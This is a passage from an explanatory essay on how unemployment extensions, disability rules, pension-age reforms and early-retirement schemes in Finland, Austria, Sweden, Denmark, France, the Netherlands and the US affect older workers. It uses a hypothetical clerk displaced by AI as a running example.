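$T$ is the occupation's exposure to technology in standard deviations, $U$ is 1 for people with access to the tunnel and 0 for everyone else, and $X$ covers age, year and, in some versions, personal characteristics. $\beta_3$ measures how much access to the tunnel magnifies the effect of technology. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the yearly chance of leaving work compared with someone in an average occupation without access.

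| Occupation | Exposure measure | No access | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | Automation risk | 0 | 1.8 |
| One standard deviation above average | Automation risk | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Average exposure | Routine tasks | 0 | 2.0 |
| One standard deviation above average | Routine tasks | 0.7 | 4.0 |

If the effects of technology and the tunnel simply added up, the figure for automation risk would be 2.9 percentage points, not 4.0. People aged 57 and 58 without access to the tunnel had about a 5% chance of leaving work each year, so four extra points is an increase of about 80%. The tunnel had the largest effect on people with basic or secondary education. University graduates in exposed occupations also left work more often, but access to the tunnel did not clearly increase this effect.

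The routine-task measure describes a claims clerk better than automation risk. People in finance and insurance made up 11% of workers in occupations with a low risk of automation and 1% in high-risk occupations, but they were slightly overrepresented in routine occupations. AI may also affect different workers. In the Finnish data, workers whose jobs needed more computer skill were less likely to leave, but AI now does much of the work that people do on computers.

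Yashiro and colleagues simulated that, with the tunnel open from 57, older workers at high risk of automation would be 16 percentage points less likely to be employed at 63 than those at low risk. Abolishing the extension cut the gap to 10 points, almost entirely because more of the high-risk group kept working. The simulation assumes that the tunnel has the same effect at every age, although the researchers could measure it directly only at 57 and 58. People in high-risk occupations also left work earlier for reasons other than the tunnel, which explains the remaining 10 points.

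### Closing the tunnel

A 2005 reform raised the age limit for extended unemployment benefits from 55 to 57 for people born in 1950 or later. *Long-Term Effects of Extended Unemployment Benefits for Older Workers* (Kyyrä and Pesola, 2017) compared workers born just before and just after the cutoff. The younger group worked an average of seven months more over the rest of their careers, with no significant difference in deaths or disability benefits. Most people in both groups would never have used the extended benefits, so the effect on those who lost their jobs must have been much larger than seven months.

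VATT reports that the younger group earned about €22,000 more in wages and drew €11,000 less in unemployment benefits. Once taxes and all other benefits are counted, each of them contributed about €15,000 more to public finances over ten years. This is strong evidence that many people in the tunnel could have worked. If they had been too ill, more of them should have moved onto disability benefits when the tunnel closed.

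The government raised the limit several more times and then decided to abolish the extension. According to KOKO Unemployment Fund's *Unemployment allowance for additional days to be replaced*, nobody born in 1965 or later can use it, and the last payments will end in 2030. Since 2023, workers aged 55 and over who lose a job for economic reasons after at least five years with the employer have been able to get a month's pay, training worth up to two months' pay and extra paid leave to look for work. A 57-year-old clerk who lost her job in 2010 could have lived on benefits until her pension, whereas a clerk born in 1969 who loses her job now would get this smaller package and then ordinary unemployment benefits.

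Finns now start drawing an earnings-related pension at 63.2 on average, up from 59.4 in 2009, according to the Finnish Centre for Pensions (2026). The Centre's director attributes much of the rise to the end of a separate unemployment pension and to a higher pension age. But better education, less strenuous work and better health also helped, so closing early exits explains only part of the rise.

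### Easier disability rules in Austria, Sweden and Finland

Austria tried something similar to the tunnel in 28 regions. In response to a steel crisis in the late 1980s, the government extended unemployment benefits there from 52 to 209 weeks. In *Fatal Attraction*, Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues (2019) report that the extension covered people aged 50 and over who had worked for at least 15 of the past 25 years, and that it was open to new claims from June 1988 to August 1993. Combined with another benefit for older jobseekers, it let men leave work at 55, three years earlier than before, and reach a pension without a gap in income. Women could leave at 50.

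Disability rules allowed an even earlier exit from work. Before 55, Austrians could get a disability pension only if their health halved their earning capacity in any reasonable occupation. From 55, they were compared with a healthy person in a similar occupation, which made it much easier to qualify. A man in an eligible region could therefore stop work at 51, draw unemployment benefits for four years and then apply for a disability pension under the easier test. On average, eligible men retired 5.5 months earlier than similar men elsewhere, and eligible women 8.5 months earlier. These averages include people who never lost their jobs.

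In 1996 Austria raised the age at which men qualified for the easier disability test from 55 to 57. Staubli (2011), in *The Impact of Stricter Criteria for Disability Insurance on Labor Force Participation*, found that the share of 55- and 56-year-old men on disability benefits fell by 6 to 7.4 percentage points. Employment rose by only 1.6 to 3.4 points, while the share on unemployment benefits rose by 3.5 to 3.9 points and the share on sick pay by about 0.7 points. More of the affected men moved to another benefit than stayed in work.

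Until 1991, unemployed Swedes aged 60 and over could get a disability pension even if they were healthy. Employers and unions could therefore agree that staff would lose their jobs at 58 years and three months, collect unemployment benefits for 450 weekdays and go directly onto a disability pension at 60. Sweden closed this route in 1991 and in 1997 removed its remaining easier rules for people aged 60 to 64. *The Employment Effect of Stricter Rules for Eligibility for DI* (Karlström, Palme and Svensson, 2008) found that the 1997 change did not raise employment in its first years, and that people drew more sick pay and unemployment benefits instead.

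Finland still has an easier disability test for private-sector workers aged 60 and over, which considers more than their health. Yashiro and colleagues report that applicants of that age seldom fail it. When the government began cutting unemployment benefits in 2018 for people who did too little to find work, disability applications rose sharply, partly because anyone with a pending claim was exempt from the cuts. The OECD has recommended ending the easier test.

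Such rules might not help the clerk. The Austrian test compared an applicant with a healthy person in a similar occupation, and her knee problems don't stop her from processing claims. She would probably have failed it for the same reason the US agency would refuse her, while a warehouse worker with the same knee problems would have passed.

### Death rates after early retirement

Kuhn and colleagues used the Austrian regions to study how early retirement affects how long people live. Ill people often retire early, but some Austrians could retire earlier only because of where they lived.

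For men, each additional year of early retirement raised the chance of dying before 73 by about 1.5 percentage points, from a base of roughly 27%, and lowered the age at death by 2.2 months. For women, it made no significant difference. The effect was larger for men in manual jobs and men already in poor health, and was similar whether they retired voluntarily or not. Lost income doesn't explain the effect, because public benefits replaced about 65% of lost earnings and the lifetime loss was small, though a sudden drop in income could still have hurt people with no savings.

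Other studies that Kuhn and colleagues review have mixed results. Norwegians who could retire earlier were no more likely to die before 77. When Sweden raised the normal retirement age of local government workers by two years, their death rates did not change. Early retirement lowered the risk of death among Dutch civil servants and improved the health of Swedish army officers. In the United States, men's death rate rises by about 2% in the month they turn 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop working.

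Differences between these groups and policies could explain the results. The Austrians who left early tended to be low-skilled and in poor health, while the Dutch civil servants and Swedish officers were better educated and better paid. The Austrian policy also moved retirement by far more than the Norwegian one did. Early retirement is probably most dangerous for men who have little money and few interests outside work, but nobody has tested this directly. The evidence gives less reason to worry about female clerks, although almost none of it concerns women who lost a desk job.

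### Raising the pension age

Governments can also keep older people in work by raising the pension age. Finland's 2017 reform began raising the minimum age from 63, a few months at a time. Nivalainen and Ilmakunnas (2025), in *Increasing statutory retirement age, labor market outcomes, and effect heterogeneity*, followed the affected people month by month in official records. The table uses figures from the Finnish Centre for Pensions (2026) to show what people were doing at the old pension age before the reform, and between the old and new ages after it.

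| Situation | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing an old-age pension | 64% | 30% |
| Working | 29% | 49% |
| Unemployed, ill, on a disability pension or otherwise not working | 7% | 21% |

The share drawing an old-age pension fell by 34 percentage points, while the share working rose by 20 points and the share doing neither rose by 14. Many of the people doing neither were probably out of work before they reached 63 and had to wait longer for a pension. The Finnish Centre for Pensions (2024) reports that employment rose most among people with little education and in the private sector, but unemployment and disability also rose most in these groups.

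In the early 2000s, Austria raised its early retirement age by two years for men and just over three for women. Staubli and Zweimüller (2013), in *Does raising the early retirement age increase employment of older workers?*, found that employment rose by about 10 percentage points among those affected and unemployment by about 12. Healthy, well-paid people mostly kept working. People with low pay or poor health more often went onto disability benefits, as they had before the reforms, or lived on unemployment benefits until they could retire.

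Ireland raised its pension age from 65 to 66 in 2014, but many employment contracts still ended at 65. People who had to retire under these contracts had to claim jobseeker's payments for a year, although few employers were likely to hire them. In 2021 the government introduced a payment for 65-year-olds who had stopped work, without requiring them to look for a job. It also dropped its plans to raise the pension age to 67 and then 68.

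Finland may soon test this on a larger scale. In October 2026, finance ministry officials proposed raising the minimum pension age by six months for each birth year until it reached 70, and ending the easier disability test that applies from age 60 (Varjonen, 2026, *Eläkeiän nostaminen on tylppä ase työurien pidentämiseen*). The ministry estimated that the higher age could add 50,000 to 120,000 people to employment in the long run (Demokraatti, 2026, *JHL ja Super tyrmäävät eläkeiän noston*). Varjonen, who works for a Finnish pension insurer, expects that more people would become unemployed instead. People over 60 already account for more than 40% of new disability pensions and a fifth of the long-term unemployed. The proposal has little political support so far.

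### Schemes for long or strenuous careers

Many countries have replaced general early retirement with schemes for people whose work has worn them out or who started work young. These schemes leave out most people who could work longer, but they also tend to leave out people who came to physical work late. The table shows how a clerk born in 1969 who started working in home care at 57 would fare.

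| Scheme | Earliest exit | Main condition | Would she qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, heavy-work pension | 60 | 45 insured years, with ten of the last 20 in arduous work | No |
| Finland, years-of-service pension | 63 | 38 years of strenuous work and reduced capacity | No |
| France, prevention account | Up to two years early | Points for night work, noise and similar strains | Hardly ever |
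| Netherlands, employer-paid exit | Up to three years early | Set by agreements in each industry | Rarely |
| Denmark, early pension | One to three years early | 42 to 44 years of work by age 61 | Possibly |
| Denmark, senior pension | Up to six years early | Long career and too little capacity for the latest job | Possibly |

Under the Austrian rule, the clerk would complete ten years of arduous work at 67, after the normal pension age. Finland's scheme would be even harder for her to qualify for. The Finnish Centre for Pensions' *Ongoing Research Projects* lists it as one of only three ways to retire before the statutory age, along with a disability pension and a partial old-age pension, which the finance ministry has suggested abolishing.

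France gives workers points for each year of exposure to certain strains, and ten points buy three months of earlier retirement. Someone exposed to one strain earns four points a year. The first 20 points usually go to training, so a late starter would have to work nights for more than seven years to retire three months early. In 2017 France also dropped heavy lifting and awkward postures from the list. An aide who spends her days helping people out of bed therefore earns nothing for the part of the job that hurts her most. (France also has a scheme for people who started work before 21. Separately, parliament has paused the rise in the general pension age from 62 to 64 until 2028.)

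In the Netherlands, employers used to face a heavy tax if they paid older staff to leave. Since 2021, payments in the last three years before pension age have been exempt from this tax up to roughly the level of the state pension, about €2,270 a month in 2025. Employers and unions in each industry decide which jobs are demanding enough to qualify, and they usually require many years of service. The exemption was temporary, but in 2024 the government, employers and unions agreed to keep it from 2026 onward.

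Denmark comes closest to covering the clerk. Its early pension is based on the length of a person's career, whatever the job, so her years at a desk count as much as years spent cleaning. To retire one year early, she would need 42 years on the labor market by age 61, which is possible if she started at 19 and had no long gaps. Denmark's senior pension is for people whose capacity to do their latest job is permanently reduced to about half a normal working week or less. If the clerk's latest job were home care, she could qualify because of her knees. US rules would still disqualify her because of her earlier claims job.

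However, the Danish schemes start late. Denmark's pension age is rising faster than almost anywhere else in Europe and will be 69 for people born in 1969. The clerk could draw a senior pension from 63 at the earliest and an early pension from 66. Until then she would depend on unemployment benefits or on a "fleksjob", a subsidized job for people with reduced work capacity. None of the schemes in the table would give her an income at 57, which the Finnish tunnel once offered.

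Costs are harder to compare because Dutch employers pay for most of their scheme, while taxpayers or pension contributors fund the others. A strict rule about past work keeps a scheme cheap, mainly because few people can meet it.

### Claiming Social Security at 62

Americans can claim a Social Security retirement pension from 62, whether or not they are ill. The pension is smaller for each month they claim before their full retirement age, which is 67 for anyone born in 1960 or later. If $m$ is the number of months before 67, the cut in percent is

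$$\tfrac{5}{9}\min(m,36) + \tfrac{5}{12}\max(m-36,\,0)$$

A person who claims at 62 is 60 months early. The first 36 months reduce her pension by 20% and the other 24 by 10%, so it is 30% smaller for the rest of her life. The table shows how this would affect the clerk if her full pension were $2,000 a month. Pensions rise with prices, so the totals are in today's dollars.

| Age when she claims | Monthly pension | Total by age 75 | Total by age 85 |
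|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | $1,400 | $218,400 | $386,400 |
| 65 | $1,733 | $208,000 | $416,000 |
| 67 | $2,000 | $192,000 | $432,000 |

Claiming at 62 pays more in total until she is about 78 years and eight months old. American women of 62 live to about 85 on average, so a typical woman would gain from waiting, but she would need another income for five years. People who have lost their jobs and spent their savings usually have to claim early, which leaves them with the smallest pensions in their eighties, when many are widowed. Claiming early also does not bring Medicare any sooner.

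Part-time home care could help the clerk if her knees can stand the work. Before 67, Social Security withholds $1 of a person's pension for every $2 she earns above a limit, which was $23,400 a year in 2025, and repays the money later through a higher pension. If the clerk worked 25 hours a week, she would earn $21,800 a year and keep her whole pension of $16,800, for a total of $38,600, or about 80% of her old salary. With one visit each weekday, her total income would be about $29,900. This is the closest thing to partial retirement that the US system offers her.

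She should also consider SSDI, which could pay her the full $2,000 if she had worked in home care for the five years since her layoff and then had to stop. She could draw the early pension while waiting for a decision.

When the full retirement age was 65, the cut for claiming at 62 was 20%. Raising that age increased the cut, which made SSDI more attractive because Congress did not reduce disability benefits. In *Aching to Retire?*, Duggan, Singleton and Song (2007) estimated that by 2005 the change had put an extra 0.6% of men and 0.9% of women aged 45 to 64 on SSDI. Many of the people affected had not yet reached their fifties by then, so the effect was still growing.

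### A bridge benefit for physical jobs

The National Academy of Social Insurance has examined a "bridge benefit" for people who have done physically challenging work and can't continue until 67, but don't qualify for SSDI. It would pay half the difference between a worker's full pension and the reduced pension she gets by claiming early. A worker with a full pension of $2,000 a month who claimed at 62 would receive $300 a month on top of her reduced pension of $1,400. The bridge benefit would total $18,000 over the five years to 67.

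Applicants would describe the physical work they had done and swear that the account was true, without a medical examination. The Social Security Administration would check the account against 20 years of employment records. People with the most strenuous jobs could qualify at 62, and the requirements would ease with age. The Academy did not estimate the program's cost, but the benefit would cost $3,600 a year for someone with the clerk's pension. Congress would have to pass a law to create the benefit and has not done so.

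The proposal suits a warehouse worker who has spent 30 years lifting, but it would probably do nothing for the clerk, who would have done home care for only about five years by age 62. A rule like Austria's, which requires ten years of heavy work in the last 20, would exclude her until 67, when the benefit ends. Shortening the requirement to five years would admit her, but also people who took easy shifts in a shop for a few years before retiring. A health test like Denmark's, based on the latest job, would prevent this, but it would require the medical examinations that the bridge benefit is meant to avoid.

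### Protecting people who can't work without drawing out those who can

Supporters of these schemes point to the physical demands of the work. Håkan Ekström, who leads a Finnish public-sector union, asks how many cleaners, nurses and personal assistants will still be fit for their jobs at 70, and how many employers would hire someone that age for heavy work, Demokraatti reports. *Men in physically demanding jobs retire earlier* (2026), a study from the Finnish Centre for Pensions, partly supports him. It finds that people with a history of strenuous work tend to spend more time on a disability pension than other people, and that the men among them also die younger. If everyone has to wait until the same age, these men get fewer years of pension, on average, for the same contributions.

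Critics reply that early retirement mostly goes to people other than the worn-out workers it is meant to help. Germany once let women with long work records retire at 60, partly to help those in demanding jobs. When it ended this option and made them wait until 63, employment rose by about a quarter among women in both demanding and undemanding jobs, and there was no sign that those in demanding jobs moved to disability or unemployment benefits instead. Most women who were too worn out to continue had already stopped working, so few of them had worked long enough to qualify.

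The prospect of early retirement can also change how people behave before they retire. Swiss construction workers have been able to retire at 60 instead of 65 since 2003. *Worsening Workers' Health by Lowering Retirement Age* (2018) compared them with other manual workers and found that sickness absence among those aged 56 to 60 rose from 3.2% to 5.6%. The paper's explanation is that workers and employers invest less in skills and health when fewer working years remain. Yashiro and colleagues likewise expect early exits to discourage training. Absence may instead have risen because workers who could count on retiring at 60 felt freer to stay home when they were ill.

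The critics are right about schemes that open to anyone above a certain age, and the Finnish tunnel is the clearest case. Their evidence is weaker for someone like the clerk. Most of the Finns who worked longer after 2005 kept jobs they already had, or found similar ones, in a growing economy. AI could leave fewer such jobs to keep, and then a higher age limit would mainly make people wait longer for benefits. This might resemble what happened after Finland's 2017 reform, when 14 of every 34 people who lost a few months of pension spent those months neither working nor retired.
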